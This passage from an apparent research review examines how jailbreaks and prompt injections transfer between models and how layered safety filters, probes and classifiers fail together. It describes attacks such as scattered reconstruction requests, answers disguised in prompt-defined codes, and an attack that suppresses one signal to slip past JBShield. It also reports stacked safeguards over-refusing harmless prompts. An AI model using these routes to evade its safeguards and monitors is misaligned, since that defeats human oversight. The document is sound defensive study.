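Jailbreaks that people write and refine by hand can also transfer between models. Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large competitions in which the public attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the one held in March and April 2025, which drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded. When the organizers tried successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had beaten the more robust models transferred best. Models from the same developer also tended to have the same weaknesses. One template, in which only the harmful task had to be changed, worked for 45% to 58% of the tested behaviors on three Gemini models, and for 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3.

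The second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), produced fuller transfer figures. Its 464 participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a file. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer met the scenario's other conditions, such as giving no sign of the attack. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The organizers then ran each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

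| Model the attacks first succeeded on | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on each of the rest |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model thus worked on most others, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a robust one. If these models were used as layers, adding a weaker one behind Opus 4.5 would have stopped 19% to 56% of the attacks that beat Opus, depending on the model. Adding Opus behind Qwen3 VL would have stopped all the tested attacks that beat Qwen. A second layer's strength can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different company.

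These rates apply to models without filters, because the organizers asked vendors to switch off any that ran by default. Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, so its row is based on a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look more common. But the organizers ran each attack only once per model, and many failed when repeated even on the model they had originally worked on, so some failures to transfer may have been due to chance.

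*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a sharper split between models. It describes a program that learned through trial and error to persuade an agent to misuse its tools. Without further training, the program succeeded 57.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, but it raised Llama 4's refusal rate from 19.2% to 30.1%.

### From chat models to filters

Nearly all of these results concern transfer between models that answer users. Angell and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should rely more on external classifiers, which they can inspect and update separately. But many such classifiers, including ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, are chat models with further training. If that training leaves most of a model's representations in place, as it did in the Llama experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a classifier might keep some weaknesses of the model it came from.

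A jailbreak that works on a chat model can still fail against an input filter, because the filter only has to recognize that the request is harmful. In the staged-attack experiments, for example, the persuasive rephrasing drew out useful harmful answers without hiding anything from the filter. Transfer rates between chat models may therefore overstate how often the same prompt would get past a filter.

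One direct test found high transfer from a chat model to filters. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) studies attacks on systems that generate several candidate answers and choose among them. Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 got past two versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI moderation services about 82% of the time on average. It is unclear from this figure alone how much the attack contributed, because the filters would have missed some harmful requests anyway. The rate was highest on one of the OpenAI services, not on Llama Guard, which comes from Llama's own developer, so a shared origin can't be the whole explanation.

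Attacks sometimes transfer very poorly from one filter to another. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested altered images on four image filters. The images fooled the filter they targeted 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but fooled other filters only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. This fits Gupta and colleagues' account of images, since the filters used different components to read them. However, the attack made harmless images look unsafe, so the study measured how often filters share false alarms, not how often they miss the same unsafe images.

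For text, whether an attack transfers can depend on what each filter forbids. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested Llama Guard 2 on texts altered to fool four small toxicity classifiers. A transfer counted only if Llama Guard classified the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. The rate was 31–42% for hateful texts about demographic groups, which Llama Guard's policy covers. It was only 1.8–3.1% overall for a collection of rude and offensive comments, which the policy doesn't cover. The second rate was low because of this gap in coverage. Llama Guard had flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in their original form, so there were few correct classifications to overturn, and an attacker could have sent most of those comments unaltered.

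A low transfer rate is reassuring only if the second filter catches the attacks. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their 33% transfer result by counting harmful answers from the whole target pipeline. New attacks can also get past many filters without being deliberately transferred. Young (2025) tested ten filters from six developers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. All ten did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public test sets. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts. If so, two filters could look strong and independent on familiar attacks and still miss the same new one.

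## Measurements of how far safeguards fail together

Transfer rates between chat models are only indirect evidence about the layers of a pipeline. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards directly. They attacked them one at a time, then gave all seven the same prompts, and finally attacked them as a stack. In their review of the literature, they found no earlier measurement of whether any two safeguards miss different attacks, though security advice often assumes that they do.

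### Seven safeguards around one model

The main tests used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because its refusal training is weak. If attacks hardly ever succeed, there are too few failures to show whether safeguards fail together. The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing very improbable text
- a token-anomaly filter, which checks surface statistics of the text without using any model
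- a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks both the prompt and the answer
- a probe that reads the model's activations about halfway through its computation
- a second probe that reads them near the start
- a priming prompt, which adds an instruction that encourages refusal
- a version of SmoothLLM, which takes a vote among answers to altered prompts

The researchers set the thresholds of the two text filters and the two probes to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They then used an automated search, which adapted to whichever safeguard it faced, to look for prompts that would elicit each of 100 harmful behaviors. They ran each search three times with different random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

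The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and between 72% and 75% of the time against five of the seven safeguards. SmoothLLM lowered the rate to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

### A baseline for shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 behaviors the attack elicited under each safeguard, then calculated the correlation between these records for all 21 pairs of safeguards. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

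But even unrelated layers tend to fail together when some requests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. If the school's cookery model will readily describe a rum cake but almost never explains how to distill spirits, attacks on two unrelated filters will both tend to succeed when they ask about the cake and fail when they ask about distilling.

To estimate how much correlation this alone would produce, the researchers compared separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard. The three possible comparisons gave correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, which is much smaller than the spread of 0.094 among the three baseline estimates.

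The researchers also adjusted for how often the attack elicited each behavior from the unprotected model, which reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the apparent overlap therefore came from the behaviors and the model.

This result shows only that the experiment couldn't attribute the safeguards' shared failures to anything they have in common, not that the safeguards fail independently. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because the uncertainty interval around a typical pair's correlation was 0.34 wide. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11, but the attack rarely got past the guard, so these correlations rest on few guard failures.

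### Layers that changed almost nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards miss the same prompts by running 800 finished prompts through every safeguard. The set contained 100 prompts from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search with no safeguard. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the 800 prompts.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Answers identical to the unprotected model's | Harmful answers |
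|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven layers had almost no effect on these prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked nothing, so both pipelines returned the unprotected model's answers. Their correlation was therefore exactly 1, which does not prove that they have the same blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison because it reveals which layers have no effect.

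These layers did block some attacks. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a gibberish suffix, but none of the fluent ones. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain wording, but none of the 300 prompts that the search had optimized against it. At the threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, the probe also blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

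### Attacks on the assembled stack

A company might predict how its whole stack of safeguards will perform by testing each layer alone and counting the behaviors that attackers elicited past every one. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on the assembled stack, where any layer could block a request.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single layer |
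|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and SmoothLLM | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full stack let through so little that its result can't be used to test the prediction. In the other five cases, the attack succeeded more often than predicted, by between 7 and 10 percentage points. None of the pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer by about 7 points, but the predicted improvement was 17.

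Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the layers. However, a gap of about this size would appear even if the layers did nothing, because the search depends partly on luck. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviors, with a correlation of 0.620. By the joint-failure formula, both succeed on the same behavior

$$0.74^2 + 0.620 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

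of the time. Someone who used the same method to predict the performance of two useless layers would therefore expect 67%, although a single attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time. The method counts a search that happened to fail as if a safeguard had stopped it. That accounts for a gap of 7 points, close to the gaps for the four pairs. With six layers, there are more chances for one search to fail by accident, so luck could also explain much of the 10-point gap.

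Whichever explanation is right, testing the layers separately made the stack look stronger than it was. A company relying on those tests would have expected the six layers together to stop over half of the attacks, but they stopped about 43%, including some that would have failed anyway.

### Harmless prompts that only the stack refuses

The evidence for interaction is much clearer in refusals of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard 100 harmless prompts on the same themes as the harmful behaviors. The unprotected model refused 8 of them and, with the priming prompt, 39. The pipelines with only the guard model or only the middle probe each refused 26.

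The full stack refused all 60 prompts that at least one layer refused by itself, plus 23 that no single layer had refused, for a total of 83. Luck in a search can't explain the extra 23 refusals, because nobody was searching for prompts and the count was the same in all three repeats.

The likely cause is that two of the layers change the model's input. The priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and SmoothLLM then has it answer damaged copies of the prompt. Together they can produce a refusal that neither would have produced alone. Changing the input also changes the activations that the probes read.

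The stack refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to test over-refusal. Ordinary users ask fewer borderline questions, so they would see fewer refusals. The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless prompts. With the other six layers added, the stack let through 2.3% of attacks and refused 83% of the same harmless prompts. The improvement in security was too small to distinguish from chance.

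The layers' false alarms overlapped, as an operator would want, so they affected 60 prompts rather than the 81 expected if the layers had refused independently. But interaction between the layers caused enough extra refusals to cancel that benefit.

### A different attack on the strongest layer

These results suggest keeping only the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model rewrote its prompts based on the replies. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per behavior, compared with 720 in the original search.

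With so few tries, the attacking model was less successful than the original search against six of the seven safeguards. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search. The original search combined ready-made sentences into prompts that the guard could recognize as jailbreak attempts, while the attacking model reworded the request itself until the guard classified it as harmless.

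Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard accounts for few of the failures. The comparison somewhat understates the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard continued from the prompts that the unprotected search had found. Even so, the guard had only a small effect in this test, though it had stopped nearly everything in another.

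The result for pairs held under the second attack. The baseline correlation fell to 0.296, and the most correlated pair exceeded it by only 0.030.

### A second model, and the quality of the grading

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama 2, another 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which refuses much more readily. Without safeguards, the original attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviors. The three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to provide a reference for comparing pairs. Attacks on the stack without the guard succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with a prediction of 1.3%. With the priming prompt alone, they succeeded 5.3% of the time. No attack succeeded in 300 attempts against the full seven-layer stack, but that stack also refused every harmless prompt.

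The results for this second model show that a high block rate can overstate how much protection a layer adds. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the model produced harmful answers to almost the same prompts with the probe as without it. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but stopped more attacks that would otherwise have worked.

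The labels behind all these figures are noisy. An automated grader labeled each answer as harmful or not, and its verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same answer twice. One of the researchers also labeled 618 answers, most of them difficult for the grader, without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the grader agreed on only 56% of the 341 answers where the grader's repeated verdicts had split, which is no better than chance.

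Substituting the human labels changed the baseline correlation from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair that excluded the guard exceeded it, so the main finding about pairs still holds. Noise of this size also can't explain the guard's reduction from 74% to 3%. It matters more for small differences, such as those among the five weakest layers.

Both models were small and already three years old, each attack was a single message, and the researchers ran the stack in only one order. The method also works best on safeguards that fail often, but those around a leading commercial model may fail too rarely for anyone to measure a correlation.

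### Better results with selected layers and fixed attacks

Carefully chosen layers can do much better than this stack, at least against attacks that don't adapt. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They discarded the defenses and combinations that most damaged the model's ordinary answers, then tested the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five attacks that had worked well on unprotected models.

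When any input filter could block a prompt, adding filters helped:

| Input filters | Average reduction in attack success |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 54.0% |
| A 20-billion-parameter filter | 70.1% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% |
| All three | 94.2% |

If the three filters missed attacks independently, together they would leave $0.46 \times 0.299 \times 0.201$, or about 2.8%, of the original attack success. They left 5.8%, roughly twice as much. The estimate is crude because the percentages are averages over different attacks and models. Some overlap is also expected because certain attacks are hard for every filter. The third filter still helped, removing more than half of what the best pair in the table had left.

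Luo and Han also combined layers at different stages. Their strongest recommended stack had two input filters, a step that modified the prompt, and three output filters that also saw the prompt. It reduced attack success by 97.4%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 100% and 96.3%. The stack refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, compared with none when the models had no defenses, so six layers do not necessarily cause severe over-refusal.

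Luo and Han acknowledge that the attacks had not adapted to the defenses. They chose attacks that succeeded on unprotected models and could have missed some that exploit particular safeguards. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows how much this can matter. Luo and Han also picked the best layers at each stage before combining them, so they could have missed two layers that were unremarkable alone but worked well together.

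### Shared mistakes among language models in general

Many filters are language models, so research on whether language models make the same mistakes is also relevant. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. Using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

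On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures.

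Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

The 60% figure can't serve as an estimate for filters. A filter has only two possible verdicts, so two filters that both miss a harmful request always agree. The useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same request. This can be rare even for two models that often choose the same wrong answer when both err.

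Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied a closer equivalent in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. This is like two filters both passing a harmful request, and the same joint-failure formula applies.

One study compared models' stated answers with probes trained to predict from the models' activations whether a claim is true. After the answers were adjusted so that the two methods accepted equally many claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, and both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from better accuracy. The rate expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

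Pairing models from different families also helped less than the correlations suggested. With one kind of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell. Some of the models from other families were less accurate, which canceled part of the benefit. A second layer's strength seems to matter more than its supplier, as in the public attack competition.

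It may be possible to choose for diversity more precisely. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared text from 38 models by measuring how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. They corrected for length and character frequency, so the measure mainly reflected the order of the text. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

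Correlations between pairs can also be misleading when there are more than two layers, because they don't determine how often all the layers fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, for 67 models answering open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, an estimate of the joint failure rate based on pairwise correlations was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A question that every model gets wrong has a large effect on the joint failure rate but only a limited effect on the correlation between any two models.

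These four studies mostly tested question answering or judgments about ordinary claims, and nobody reworded the questions to make the models fail. The studies are good evidence that different companies' models can make the same mistakes, but they don't measure how often two safety filters will miss the same attack.

### How to combine the verdicts

The effect of shared mistakes depends on the rule for combining the layers' verdicts. In the stacks described so far, any layer could block a request. A stricter rule blocks a request only when every layer flags it. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and they make these mistakes independently.

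| Rule | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer may block | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both layers must agree | 19% | 0.25% |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but the combination then misses more harmful requests than either layer does alone. In general it lets through

$$p_1 + p_2 - P(\text{both miss}),$$

because a request passes if at least one layer misses it. Correlated misses therefore have the opposite effect under the two rules. If the layers always miss the same requests, either rule lets through 10%. For the rule that lets either layer block, this is ten times worse than independence, while for the rule that requires agreement it is an improvement.

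An attacker also has an easier job when the layers must agree to flag a prompt. JBShield, a defense that reads a model's activations, looks for one signal that a prompt is harmful and another that it is a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are strong enough. This rule is reasonable because a jailbreak should show both signals. JBShield's developers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded.

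In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically against JBShield. Across five set-ups on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. The attack weakened the sign of harmfulness and left the sign of a jailbreak active, but that sign alone was not enough to trigger the defense. Recalibrating the defense with different numbers of examples did not remove the weakness.

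A rule that blocked prompts on either signal would have caught those particular prompts. But the attacker could then have tried to weaken both signals, and the rule would probably have flagged more harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar instead built a replacement that checks whether the signs of refusal are consistent across several stages of the model's computation. Their best attack on it, made with full knowledge of the design, succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation.

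Averaging the layers' scores is a compromise between these rules. It can catch a request that looks slightly suspicious to every layer but not suspicious enough for any one of them to block. But a layer with a blind spot can lower the average enough to let through a request that another layer correctly flagged. If one cookery filter gives a disguised request for rum punch a score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.475, and the request passes if the threshold is 0.5.

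The rules are hard to compare fairly unless they produce the same number of false alarms. Suppose an operator wants to block at most 5% of harmless prompts, using two signals that can each block a prompt alone. If the operator doesn't know how the false alarms overlap, they have to divide the allowance, for example by giving each signal 2.5%. If the two signals often flag the same harmless prompts, the total is below 5%, and the thresholds are less sensitive than they could have been.

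*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four ways to combine detection signals in models that write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. On one attack, the usual rule, which lets any single signal block, had a detection score of 0.287. Setting one threshold for the strongest signal, based on how the signals behave together on harmless prompts, scored 0.295, and adding the signals scored 0.287. A weighted combination fitted to data did much better, at 0.565. This is a single result, and fitting the weights requires examples of attacks, so the advantage could shrink on new attacks.

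Majority voting has the same weakness as averaging, since several layers with the same blind spot can outvote one that recognizes the attack. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information such a panel contains. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge, among other tasks, whether one sentence followed from another. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

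$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On one set of sentences, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or using a statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

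Voting among answers from a single model can fail in a similar way. SmoothLLM relies on the assumption that altering a jailbreak will break it, so most altered copies of the prompt will produce refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, the separate search against SmoothLLM succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15% against the unprotected model. They suggest that the alterations can disrupt the model's refusals instead of the attack, so that most copies produce harmful answers and the vote selects one of them. The same may have happened in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

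However, most of the difference between 15% and 50% arose because the search against SmoothLLM found stronger prompts. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 42% of those prompts, compared with 53% when SmoothLLM was in place. With only 100 prompts, that 11-point difference could be due to chance. SmoothLLM's voting rule may have harmed this model, but it helped Vicuna, reducing harmful answers to the same prompts from 74% to 60%.

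## Tests of classifiers that read prompts and answers together

Developers can respond to the gaps between layers by adding more layers, or by merging two of them so that a single classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic has tried both arrangements on its own models, and its published tests come closest to a direct comparison of the two.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

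*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first design, in which an input filter checked each prompt and an output filter checked each answer. Both filters were language models with further training. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model wrote example prompts and answers based on the list. Software then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to make the filters' training data more varied.

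The output filter never received the prompt. It updated its score after every token, so the system could stop an answer partway through. The designers realized that a model could answer in a code that only the prompt explained. They relied on the input filter to prevent this. It ran before the model answered, and they trained it to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

Anthropic red-teamed an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got them answered. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it had at least half as much harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards. The participants submitted 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Methods in nine of the reports got more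 than six questions answered, but none got all ten answered.

That version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A later version used smaller classifiers and a list that covered chemical weapons. On a sample of ordinary conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone, and it required 23.7% more computation. Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against it, compared with 86% against the model alone. But the participants had spent their thousands of hours attacking the earlier, stricter version, so the red-teaming result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty program on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. It presumably meant another program, because Sharma and colleagues report none.

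The first study also measured each layer's contribution, using a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier layers. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output filter alone, so the correlation between the two filters' misses can't be determined from these results.

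### Attacks on the link between prompt and answer

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past separate filters. In one, the reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text for the model to reassemble. This leaves the input filter with no recognizable request to block.

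In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. A filter can undo some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the answer alone, but others can be understood only with the prompt. For example, if a pupil tells a school's cookery assistant to use another word for rum, the recipe looks innocent to a filter that reads only the answer. More training can't fully solve this problem, because the answer doesn't contain the information needed to interpret it.

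Disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with four options each. It answered 74.2% correctly normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Since guessing would score 25%, the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 85%. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the losses reassured them, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

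### One classifier for the whole exchange

An exchange classifier starts by scoring the prompt alone, as an input filter does. Once the model begins to answer, the classifier scores the prompt together with the answer so far, and repeats this after each new batch of tokens. It stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time.

Let $r_{1:j}$ be the first $j$ tokens of the answer to prompt $q$, and let $t_e$ be the classifier's threshold. The system releases the answer up to token $k$ only if

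$$f_e(q, r_{1:j}) < t_e \quad \text{at every check } j \le k.$$

The check at $j=0$ covers the prompt alone. All later checks use both texts, which the rule for separate filters never does.

Cunningham and colleagues expected reading the prompt and answer together to help against both attacks. A scattered request often becomes visible once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code is easier to recognize next to the instructions that set it up. Their ordinary input filter worked well as an exchange classifier without special training when they gave it the answer too.

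They then compared the two arrangements through red-teaming with eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the system with the exchange classifier.

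### How certain the improvement is

The ratio of the two discovery rates is

$$\frac{13/695{,}000}{2/226{,}000} \approx 2.1.$$

The paper gives the ratio as 2.2. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty from such small counts. The ratio would have been 1.4 with one more discovery against the exchange classifier and 4.2 with one fewer.

If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would account for an average of 3.7 of the 15 discoveries, because it received 24.5% of the queries. It would account for two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no improvement, or an exchange classifier that is twice as vulnerable.

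Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats discoveries as independent. A participant can develop several attacks from one weakness, and participants differ greatly in skill. The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort, since one person may send thousands of automated variations while another spends a day planning ten queries.

The number of attacks that got answers to all eight questions gives weaker support. Participants found four such attacks against the separate classifiers and one against the exchange classifier, but the ratio falls to 1.3 after adjusting for the number of queries. The four took an average of 27 hours to develop and the one took 100, but these are the participants' own estimates, and a single attack is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

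The systems also used different models to judge the answers. The old output filter was a small internal model, while the new system used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the larger model rather than from having one classifier read both the prompt and the answer. A fairer test would give two classifiers of the same size the same answers and withhold the prompt from one of them.

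The tests also used different models, with the separate classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protecting Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because the earlier study had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model's own training. That is plausible, but the models may also differ in how well they can follow a request in a complicated disguise. Opus 4 might have given attackers more useful answers, and if so, the comparison understates the exchange classifier's advantage.

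The exchange classifier doesn't seem to have done better by refusing more. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and on real traffic the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers.

The best reason to expect an improvement is therefore that the exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which it may need to interpret the answer. The red-teaming counts are consistent with this reasoning but are weak evidence on their own.

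### A cascade to reduce the cost

To make the joined design cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues put two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the large one. If reading everything with the large classifier costs 1, the cascade costs

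$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the safeguards 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier.

A cascade of this kind blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage adds no protection and can let through attacks that the second would catch. The researchers limited these misses by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They could tolerate the false alarms because a flag at that stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

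OpenAI has used a different kind of first stage. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then decides whether the content is harmful. The first classifier doesn't have to recognize an attack, but an attacker who disguises the subject could keep the second from running.

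Red-teamers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to Anthropic's cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in its conference abstract that no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote in the full paper, however, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't include how many there were or how they worked. The bounty program's failure to find such an attack therefore didn't show that none existed.

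Anthropic also replaced four of the program's eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading criteria to practice on, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Some changes should have helped the attackers, but the new rewards may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that worked on only six questions, which would still have counted as serious vulnerabilities.

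### Adding a probe to the classifier

The final design replaced the small first-stage classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a simple probe could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

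The probe scores each token by adding up its activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. One unusual token could trigger a false alarm, so the system averages the scores over neighboring tokens. Training was harder because each example had one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score without being penalized.

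When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, an external classifier, adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining the probe with an external classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped much less. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two external classifiers' scores being more correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the external classifier's. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested it on, and none of the attacks targeted the combination.

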